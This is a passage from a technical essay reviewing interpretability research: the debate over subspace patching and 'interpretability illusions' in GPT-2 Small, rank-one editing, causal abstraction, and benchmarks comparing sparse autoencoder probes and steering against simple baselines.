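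Subspace patching and ROME both change the MLP's output along one fixed vector. A patch along v adds a multiple of Wv, and a rank-one edit adds a multiple of c. For any such patch, Makelov and colleagues could construct a rank-one edit that gives the same output at the patched token. The edit also applies to every other token, but this made a negligible difference to the predictions. Conversely, a slightly generalised patch closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the patch's nullspace part, all rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

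An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. This does not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the model had stored the fact in that layer. However, the evidence that these layers do not store the facts is weaker than the evidence about how the patches work. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that a fact accumulates over several middle layers, in which case patching one whole layer could have little effect even if that layer stores part of the fact.

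Later work has mostly supported the separation between location and editing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model as the likely site of truthfulness. With a simple steering method, changing these heads made answers more truthful than changing 16 random heads did. When they optimised the edits instead, the random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads sampled at random, five could match the effect of fine-tuning the entire model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. These results cover only one model and one dataset, but they suggest that a comparison with random heads can seem to confirm a location simply because the edits are weak.

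The location that causal tracing identifies may also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, though the tool's developers give only a handful of such examples. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), however, studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33. These figures compare whole layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so they don't contradict the earlier result, but they do suggest that "unrelated" is too strong as a general rule.

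### Evidence to collect before trusting a direction

Makelov and colleagues still recommend DAS, which found the good direction in GPT-2 Small as well as the bad one, but they advise running it at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through that token's residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there. Information can bypass a patch in an MLP because the residual stream carries it around the layer.

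They also ask for evidence beyond the effect on the output, and their own tests of the residual-stream direction illustrate what this involves. They removed the part that later components ignore, compared the result with a patch of the whole activation, and looked for the components that write to the direction and read from it. They also compared the direction with one found by another method and examined how it behaves on ordinary web text. Several of these tests depended on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which had already identified the relevant heads. Nobody has done that work for most behaviours, and the residual stream has no obvious nullspace to remove, so researchers will often have fewer checks available.

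Some papers have adopted the advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that patches in the residual stream and chooses subspaces by how nearly independent they are of each other rather than by the size of their effect. A mixture of u and w would fail that criterion because it splits information that belongs together.

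Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn one of the checks into a general standard, under which every learned direction is compared with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect. At most places they tested inside the models, the directions learned by DAS with its usual training objective had larger effects than the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect the network itself produces instead of rewarding ever larger effects. By this standard, the effect of even the good direction in GPT-2 Small looks a little inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole residual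 stream.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion", and the three-unit network shows why someone might object. Patching from 5 into 1 along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives the hidden state (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, which is 4 lower than before. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead raises the output by 4. So the first two units may contain two working directions whose effects cancel whenever both change together, rather than being idle. One can also rotate the axes so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 takes the role of the third unit, while one of the other two new axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description.

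Makelov and colleagues raise both points themselves and give reasons for preferring the simpler explanation of GPT-2 Small. Strong effects that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. A random MLP gives the same result, so finding the direction reveals little about what the trained MLP learned. Known circuits also use few components, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads took part. Rotating the axes in a real model would mean mixing the activations of separate components, such as attention heads and MLPs, which seem to do different jobs.

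I think these reasons make the simpler story more likely, but they are arguments about plausibility.

The term "illusion" implies that there is a true explanation to compare against, but Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) focused their objection on this gap in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

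## Replying to a critique of one's own method: the defence of subspace patching

Wu and colleagues published their reply in January 2024. Its seven authors include all five of the researchers who introduced DAS. The two groups had already read each other's drafts. Christopher Potts, one of the five, had given feedback on the critique, and Geiger had helped to write parts of it. Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda then commented on a draft of the reply. Wu and colleagues did not dispute the critique's measurements, only what they mean. Their argument has four steps:

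1. In effect, the critique calls a patch an illusion if it works much less well once researchers remove the nullspace part of the direction.

2. A direction that the critique accepts as good can also fail this test, so the test does not identify illusions.

3. The evidence from real language models is weak anyway. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 Small almost never changes the model's answer, and Makelov and colleagues fitted each of their directions for facts to a single pair of facts.

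4. If someone does find strong examples, they will be discoveries about how networks work and not illusions.

### What the reply means by "illusion"

Suppose that researchers patch from A into B along a direction v in the hidden activations of an MLP, and let D be the difference a_A − a_B. The patch changes the layer's output by (v·D) W v, where W is the layer's output matrix. Wu and colleagues split v into a nullspace part n and a rowspace part r. Since W maps n to zero, the change equals

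(n·D) W r + (r·D) W r

The size of the change depends on how the two inputs differ along n, which W maps to zero, in the first term and along r in the second. Patching along r alone leaves only the second term. Wu and colleagues define the illusion effect as the result of patching along v minus that of patching along r, and a direction counts as illusory if patching along r has a much weaker effect than patching along v.

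This describes the critique's main experiment accurately, but Makelov and colleagues present it in the preprint as one of several checks, not as a definition. Their formal definitions are of disconnected and dormant directions. They still rely heavily on the check, because their first reason for calling the MLP direction illusory is that its effect largely disappears without the nullspace part. A good direction that fails the same check would be a real problem for their argument.

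### The counterexample

Wu and colleagues found such a direction in the critique's three-unit network, which has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives the expected output of 5.

The rowspace of the output weights contains only multiples of (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies in it is r = (0, 0.4, 0.2). The two hidden states differ by D = (4, 0, 4), so r·D = 0.8, and patching along r gives

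(1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (1, 0.32, 1.16)

The output is 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8. Removing the nullspace part cuts the increase from 4 to 0.8, so the good direction is an illusion by the reply's definition.

Wu and colleagues stop there, but the same test on the bad direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, makes their case stronger. Its rowspace part is about (0, 0.57, 0.28), and patching along that gives

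(1, 0, 1) + (0, 0.64, 0.32) = (1, 0.64, 1.32)

with an output of 2.6. The bad direction keeps 40% of its effect and the good one keeps 20%, so the test ranks them the wrong way round.

Both figures depend on the length of r, however. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and r is shorter than that. Because r enters the formula twice, a length of s multiplies the effect by s². Here s² is 0.2 for the good direction and 0.4 for the bad one, which are exactly the shares that survive. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues mention that the critique's code rescales both parts to length one, and they expect this to make the illusion effect even larger. On this network, it removes the effect altogether:

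| Patch from 5 into 1 | Good direction | Bad direction |
|---|---|---|
| Along the whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| Along its rowspace part, original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Along its rowspace part, length one | 5 | 5 |

The last row is the same for both because the rowspace has only one dimension, so every direction that affects the output has the same rescaled rowspace part, up to sign. Patching along that part copies everything the output depends on.

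The counterexample therefore refutes the definition in the reply, but not the version of the test that, according to the footnote, the critique's code ran. Both the good direction and the bad one pass that version. This is a problem for Makelov and colleagues, because the test cannot detect the illusion in the example they built to illustrate it.

GPT-2 Small is a better case for the critique. The rowspace of its MLP has 768 dimensions, so the rescaled test can tell directions apart, and the suspicious direction's effect on the logit difference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The fall would probably have been steeper with the reply's unscaled version, because the rowspace part has a length of about 0.75 and the change in the layer's output would have been only 56% as large. Another piece of evidence is the comparison with a patch of the whole layer, which Tanyel and Ayvaz later turned into a general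 standard. In the three-unit network, patching the whole hidden layer gives 5, since every signal has to pass through it. In GPT-2 Small, patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer, and the counterexample has no bearing on that result.

A good direction can rely on its nullspace part, and Wu and colleagues explain why this should be normal. The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, later weights determine which directions matter, and the two sets of directions need not match. They therefore agree with the critique that the effect it describes in MLPs will be common, but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

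### Whether the patches found anything

DAS belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. Researchers write a simple program that might describe a network, match the program's variables to parts of the network, and then make corresponding changes to both. For the name task, the program might check whether the repeated name came first, then use the result to pick the other name. Interchange accuracy measures how often the network and the program still give the same output after these changes.

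Wu and colleagues compare the suspicious direction's 4.2% with the model's 91.6% accuracy on the task, and with the roughly 85% they had reached with DAS in the language model Alpaca. They interpret 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". On this view no illusion needs explaining, because a researcher who followed the designers' practice would have rejected the direction at once.

The preprint already contained the defence that several components share the job, so patching just one will rarely change the answer. Wu and colleagues refer to that discussion but do not rebut it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a successful patch. The 4.2% is useful to someone who wants to know whether a direction controls the answer, but less informative for someone looking for one contributor among several, who needs a measure that registers partial effects.

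Makelov and colleagues measured the effect of a patch by fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). Wu and colleagues object that FLDD can be large even when the patch barely changes the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong name the rest, and a patch lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025. The logit difference falls from 0.020 to 0.010, which is an FLDD of 50%, but the right name is still more probable.

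The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 Small is rarely so close to an even split between the two names. It gives the right name the higher probability in more than 99% of the test sentences, and at the average logit difference of 3.3, the right name gets 96% of the probability that the two names share. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower this to 85%. That change is modest and would seldom flip the answer, but it is about forty times the change in the reply's example. The objection is a good reason to report the starting logit difference along with FLDD, but it does not show that the patch did nothing. Wu and colleagues themselves welcome logit-based measures as a supplement to interchange accuracy.

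Wu and colleagues also object to the critique's use of histograms. Makelov and colleagues plotted how well activations along each part of the direction separate the two name orders, and concluded that the rowspace part is mostly dormant. Wu and colleagues reply that such plots show only correlation, and cite earlier work by Huang and others in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no causal effect on tasks using it. This warning is sound in general, but the critique did not depend on the histograms. Makelov and colleagues also patched each part separately, and the nullspace part's lack of effect follows from the weights.

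In the factual recall experiments, the patches usually did change the answer, so Wu and colleagues cannot rely on low interchange accuracy as a defence and instead criticise the design. Makelov and colleagues had trained one direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This setup matches only a program that returns the answer to whichever prompt the activation came from. Any model that answers the prompts correctly will match that program somewhere, and many directions may produce the match. Since DAS learns its directions from data, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train it on many examples and test it on others, as they would with any learned model. They expect the directions that Makelov and colleagues found to fail on new facts.

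This is probably their best objection to the critique's experiments. A direction that works for one pair of facts is poor evidence of a general mechanism for recalling facts, and careful users of DAS would not have mistaken it for one. But the objection matters less for the critique's argument about editing. Rank-one editing also changes one fact at a time, so a patch fitted to a single pair is enough to show that a successful edit need not reveal where the model stores the fact.

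Wu and colleagues also repeated the name experiment, using 200 training pairs and the critique's scripts for generating sentences. They found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 with an interchange accuracy of 70%, and one in the MLP with 4%. The critique had reported 74.8% and 4.2%. They then traced where the information first appears. Accuracy was about 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads, and 69% at the end of the layer. It was 0% at the input and output of the MLPs in every layer. No single attention head in layer 8 was enough, and the two most important heads together gave an accuracy below 20%.

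They conclude from these results that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about the order of the names. That is too strong, since the critique had shown that the nullspace part of its direction separates the two orders well. The activations contain the information, but the model does not seem to use it. Both papers agree that it seems to go unused, and the critique's whole argument starts from there.

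### The joint version at ICLR

The ICLR paper has the same title as the 2023 preprint and the same numbers in its main table, but it differs in several ways:

| | 2023 preprint | ICLR 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Makelov, Lange, Nanda | Makelov, Lange, Geiger, Nanda |
| Main claim in the abstract | Manipulating behaviour and locating features are aims that diverge | Naïve approaches to subspace interventions can produce illusions |
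| How common the effect is | The abstract promises evidence that it is prevalent | The abstract promises an argument that it ought to be |
| Overfitting | Discussed as a possible concern about the results | The introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset |
| Why "illusion" is the right word | A long discussion, which admits that there is no definition of a true explanation | No such discussion |
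| The three-unit network | In the main text | In an appendix, with the sign of one weight reversed |
| Patches and rank-one edits | Experiments in both directions | Only the step from a patch to an equivalent edit |
| Subspaces of 100 dimensions | Theory and an experiment | Theory only |

In the new abstract, Makelov and colleagues limit their criticism to naïve uses of the method and are more cautious about prevalence. But they also strengthened a claim by dropping the word "necessarily" in the ICLR paper. In the preprint, they had written that an edit can work "without necessarily relying on" a stored fact.

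In an appendix to the ICLR paper, Makelov and colleagues also state a testable hypothesis that some trained language model has a direction in its MLP activations along which patching has a strong effect, and that this effect shrinks considerably when researchers remove the nullspace part. This reduction is very close to the quantity that Wu and colleagues had used to define "illusion". The hypothesis is only that such a direction exists, so one example would confirm it. The counterexample cannot refute it, because Makelov and colleagues do not claim here that every such direction is bad.

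Another appendix figure shows the three-unit network with its axes rotated so that the bad direction becomes one of the hidden units. Its caption calls this network "analytically identical" to the original for anyone who patches arbitrary subspaces, which is close to the reply's position. Wu and colleagues had made the same point by rewriting the network as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways.

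Even so, the joint paper uses the word "illusion" throughout and does not cite the reply. Readers of the proceedings alone would not learn that one of its authors had rejected the label in another paper. Neither text explains how the four authors agreed on the wording. The abstract also exists in more than one version. In the paper, it says that earlier work on the name task "informs an understanding of the location of a feature", but the version listed for Makelov and colleagues in an online index of the proceedings refers to "the ground truth feature". The difference is awkward because the preprint had acknowledged that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define.

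The exchange settled most of the factual questions. Two groups got nearly the same results for the name task, and both found that DAS works well in the residual stream and that the layer 8 MLP plays little part. They agree that directions like the suspicious one are probably common. Arithmetic alone shows that reliance on the nullspace cannot by itself define a bad direction, and that the reply's footnote about rescaling is wrong for the network it discusses.

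The critique and the reply did not settle whether a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate is part of how a network works. More experiments of the same kind would not help, since both sides predict the same results. The answer may depend on what the explanation is for. It has to include such pathways if it is meant to predict what the network will do under patches and edits, but can leave them out if it is meant to explain the network's answers to ordinary sentences. Most papers that use DAS to locate a feature are making claims about how the network handles ordinary sentences.

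### Flexible maps and unusual activations

DAS can only rotate the axes of an activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a broader challenge to causal abstraction. They proved that if researchers allow any invertible map between activations and the program's variables, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

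The map translates an activation into a code in which one entry might stand for the order of the names. Researchers change that entry and translate the code back into an activation. A sufficiently flexible map can send the changed code to whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer, even if the network never computed the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the same name task, reaching 100% interchange accuracy with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

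This result affects how to read the objection about 4.2%. Wu and colleagues had written that a program with an interchange accuracy of 100% is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. With an unrestricted map, that statement can be true of a network that has learned nothing. A low score may still be a reason to reject a direction, but a high one means little unless researchers also limit the map. DAS does limit the map, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but DAS has to assume that networks store the relevant information along directions. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

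Geiger and Thomas Icard, who both co-wrote the reply, took up the wider question with Jacqueline Harding in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They argue that researchers can best approach such questions through generalisation and prediction. Testing for generalisation should expose maps that merely memorise their training examples, since these should fail on new ones. It also fits the reply's objection to directions trained and tested on one pair of facts. It is less effective against the original critique, because the suspicious direction in GPT-2 Small kept its effect on the logit difference in new sentences and so had generalised, at least within the task.

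Other researchers have looked at the activations that patches produce. Wu and colleagues had argued that researchers should study variation among the activations that real inputs can cause, and that interchange interventions operate on this set by construction. The activations that go into a patch do belong to this set, but the resulting activation need not. In the three-unit network, the set is the line of points (x, 0, x). Patching along the good direction gives (1, 0, 5) and patching along the bad one gives (3, 2, 1), neither of which any input can produce.

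Potts also co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2026). It found that common interventions often push activations away from those that a network normally computes. Some of these shifts are harmless, for instance because they lie along directions that do not affect behaviour. Others activate hidden pathways and change the output in ways that normal inputs would not, which is much the same concern that the critique raised. Grant and colleagues change the training objective so that patched activations stay closer to normal ones, which should make harmful shifts less likely. They do not try to decide whether the hidden pathways are real.

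Closeness to normal activations is an imperfect guide, though, as the three-unit network shows. The good patch produces (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.83 from the nearest point on the line of normal activations. The bad patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 away, so researchers who kept whichever patch stayed closer to normal would keep the bad one.

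## Comparing a method with simple baselines: sparse autoencoders in probing and steering

Disputes over whether a network uses a pathway depend partly on definitions. Whether a tool does a job better than its competitors is easier to settle, provided that the comparison is fair. Sparse autoencoders were among the most popular tools in the field by early 2025, but there was little evidence on whether they outperformed other methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cited three papers in which autoencoders had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not. Each of the three successes concerned a single example, and the baselines varied in quality.

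### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should train competing methods on the same examples and test them on examples not used for training or for choosing between versions of a method. Suppose 20 autoencoders would all score 0.80 on an unlimited test set, but a finite test set adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on average, and will seem to beat a baseline whose true score is 0.82.

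Researchers also need to tune the methods equally. Most methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, and researchers have more reason to keep adjusting their own method than a rival one. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each type of probe.

Giving each method the same information about the target concept is difficult because the methods use different kinds of information. To detect sarcasm, for example, a linear probe needs labelled examples, while a prompt needs only a description. An autoencoder needs neither during training, but someone must then pick the sarcasm latent out of thousands, either from written descriptions of the latents or by checking which one best separates labelled examples. A researcher who uses labels for this should give the baseline the same labels. If the supposed advantage of autoencoders is that they work without labels, they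 should be compared with other methods that do too.

Finally, the task should matter to people who have no interest in autoencoders. Developers often compare autoencoders by reconstruction error, which is easy to measure and improve, but few people need a reconstruction for its own sake. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because researchers already use probes, for example to catch models trained to misbehave in response to a hidden cue.

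### Probes on 113 datasets

Latents carry less information than the activations they came from, which puts a probe trained on them at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that latents would make up for this when training examples are scarce or unrepresentative. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn misleading patterns.

The researchers collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and trained probes on the layer 20 activation at the last token. Their five baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the autoencoder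 probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

They tested whether someone who already had the five baselines would gain from adding autoencoder probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, which are examples set aside for this choice, and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes in the pool and took the difference. If the best baseline scored 0.90 on both sets, and an autoencoder probe scored 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data, they would select the autoencoder probe from the larger pool and the test AUC would fall by 0.02. Adding a method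 can therefore lower the test AUC, as it can for a real user, who has to choose before seeing the test results.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected much benefit under such easy conditions, so they tried four harder ones:

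| Condition | What they changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The pool with and without autoencoder probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | The pool with and without autoencoder probes |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped at random | Logistic regression and one autoencoder probe |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered in eight datasets, for instance by translation | Logistic regression and one autoencoder probe |

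They compared single probes in the last two conditions because validation data with wrong labels, or from before the shift, would be unreliable for choosing a method.

Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, and they often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. Their average AUC was also lower than logistic regression's in every condition. The zero difference between the pools does not by itself show that autoencoder probes are worse, since a method that only equalled the baselines would also add nothing.

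For one of the shifted datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues translated English texts into French. A single latent had detected the phrase "living room" in the English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on the translations. The latent was not active on the French phrase, so it had detected the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for advantages beyond accuracy, such as finding faults in datasets. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent flagged sentences that looked ungrammatical despite their labels. Logistic regression could find such sentences too. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than logistic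 regression did.

The latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, but the two classifiers had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. With only two possible labels, a classifier gets a mislabelled sentence right by disagreeing with its label. One that disagrees with the labels more often will do well on this subset, even if it is no better overall.

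Another apparent success depended on a weak baseline. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. To use information from the whole text, they took each latent's highest value across all tokens, and for the baseline they did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations. This method suits latents better, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own. If two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), taking the highest value of each coordinate gives (3, 4), which resembles neither.

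Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to use:

score = α₁(x₁·v) + α₂(x₂·v) + … + α_T(x_T·v)

Here x_t is the activation at token t and v is the direction that detects the concept. The α's are attention weights, which depend on how far each x_t extends along a second learned vector q.

Autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used the whole text and the baselines still used the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once both could choose between the last token and the whole text. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 (the paper describes 60 datasets), so the changes rest on a few cases. But a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the researchers being repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until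 they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction had improved over the same period, which is a reason to doubt that better reconstruction predicts usefulness.

They list several limits to their conclusions. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probing only a little, and further changes to the autoencoder probes might raise their scores. Gallifant and colleagues had made several such changes and reported better results than baselines on safety-related datasets, but they had compared their probes only with single-token probes.

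### Steering towards 500 concepts

Steering has no correct output to check against, so a benchmark needs some other way to score it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for both steering and concept detection. Zhengxuan Wu had also led the reply about subspace patching, and Geiger and Potts worked on both papers.

AxBench uses two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of autoencoder latents, so every concept had a matching latent. The other methods learned the concept from 144 short texts or worked from its description. Another language model wrote half of these texts as responses expressing the concept, and the other half were ordinary responses from the model under test. The test data for detection also contained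 harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a river bank for a concept about banking.

The simplest steering method, difference in means, computes a direction from two averages:

w = (average activation on positive texts) − (average activation on negative texts)

A researcher can detect the concept by projecting an activation onto the direction w, or steer towards it by adding a multiple of w. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, instead uses gradient descent to learn one direction for both detection and steering. Training adjusts the direction so that adding it to the model's activations makes the positive responses more likely. The amount added depends on how strongly the text's activations already extend along that direction.

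For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Strong enough steering can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence while ignoring the question. If that response were rated 2, 0 and 2, an ordinary average would still give it a score of 1.33.

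Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions per concept, using half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half for the final score. The table below shows the main results, averaged over the four layers. LoRA and LoReFT are both forms of finetuning. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT learns a small edit to the activations.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against autoencoders |
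|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
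| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Most responses steered with autoencoders or difference in means scored zero. Each response was rated 0, 1 or 2 on three points, and a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. The lowest possible overall score above zero was 1, so a mean of 0.165 implies that at least 83% of the responses steered with autoencoders scored zero. For difference in means, it was at least 76%. Difference in means beat autoencoders, but both scored far below prompting.

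Win rates compare average scores concept by concept and count a tie as half a win. Many scores were zero, so there were probably many ties, which pull the rates towards 50%. In the text, Wu and colleagues report win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference in means. The averages in their table are 81.8% and 58.7%, and ReFT-r1 does not reach 88% at any of the four layers. The text may contain figures from an earlier draft. The ranking is the same either way, but anyone citing a win rate should specify whether it comes from the text or the table.

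ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on one layer of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401. The benchmark's designers had invented ReFT-r1 themselves, and it did best among the methods that steer with a single direction. They tuned each method separately, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

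Detection results depend heavily on how researchers choose the latent. Choosing it with the labelled texts raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from relying on the written descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions often miss abstract concepts and partly explain the poor results, a point that later replies to AxBench take up. However, choosing latents with the labelled texts did not improve steering. The linear probe likewise had nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. A direction that reveals whether a concept is present may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

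Counting words, without looking inside the model, gave an AUC of 0.914 on the detection test. A language model wrote the positive texts, so they probably contain telltale vocabulary. Detection is therefore a weak test of any method meant to read a model's internal concepts, but scoring below word counts is still a serious problem for an autoencoder.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team posted its own negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. The team said this and parallel work had led it to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. Senthooran Rajamanoharan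 and Neel Nanda also co-wrote the paper with Kantamneni, so the two groups behind these results overlap.

In the discussion below the post, a member of the team said the harmful-intent experiment was one of several reasons. Other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, including one to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Autoencoders also had known defects, such as missing concepts and latents that stayed inactive on texts that should have activated them. The few successes seemed contrived, the team member added, and if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

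Sam Marks, who had used autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a classifier, objected to part of this reasoning. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on new kinds of data. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If such classifiers don't generalise better, the negative result concerns interpretability more broadly, not a defect of autoencoders.

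The team member replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about. They said slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. The gap is reasonable evidence against the autoencoders the team tested, but weaker evidence against decomposing activations in general, since a model may not represent harmful intent in the way the people who labelled the data define it.

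Marks also distinguished two lessons from a strong baseline. The first is that people had learned less about autoencoders from the original success than they thought, and the second is that the task did not need interpretability. The gender-bias result illustrates both. Marks's group had removed the bias without labelled data that isolated gender, which few other methods could do even in principle, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, though the argument for using interpretability when such data are missing still held.

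All of these tests start from a concept someone has already named. The comparisons therefore refute the claim that the autoencoders tested were better at detecting or producing known concepts in these tasks, but they do not test whether autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team made the same point in its discussion, where it called this use promising but less ambitious than the original hope of a complete and precise decomposition.

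Claims about discovery also need baselines. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams had to work out what was wrong with a model. Searching the model's training data by meaning was a good alternative to using autoencoders.

### Neurons as a baseline

A model's own neurons, the hidden units of its MLP layers, are another baseline, since they need no labels and no extra training. Researchers had largely abandoned them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which was a main motive for building autoencoders. AxBench and the 113-dataset study both left neurons out.

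Earlier studies of circuits used the coordinates of an MLP's output as the neuron baseline. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these were the wrong numbers to treat as neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately before its output matrix mixes them, so there is no reason for any single output coordinate to mean anything.

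They compared the options on subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The aim is to find the smallest circuit, or set of units, that accounts for the choice of verb. They measured the logit difference m between the right and wrong verbs in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average value. Their measure of faithfulness is

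(m with only the circuit intact − m with every unit averaged) / (m in the full model − m with every unit averaged)

If the full model has a difference of 5, averaging every unit reduces it to 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.6, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but averages the circuit's units and leaves the rest of the model intact. A good circuit has faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0.

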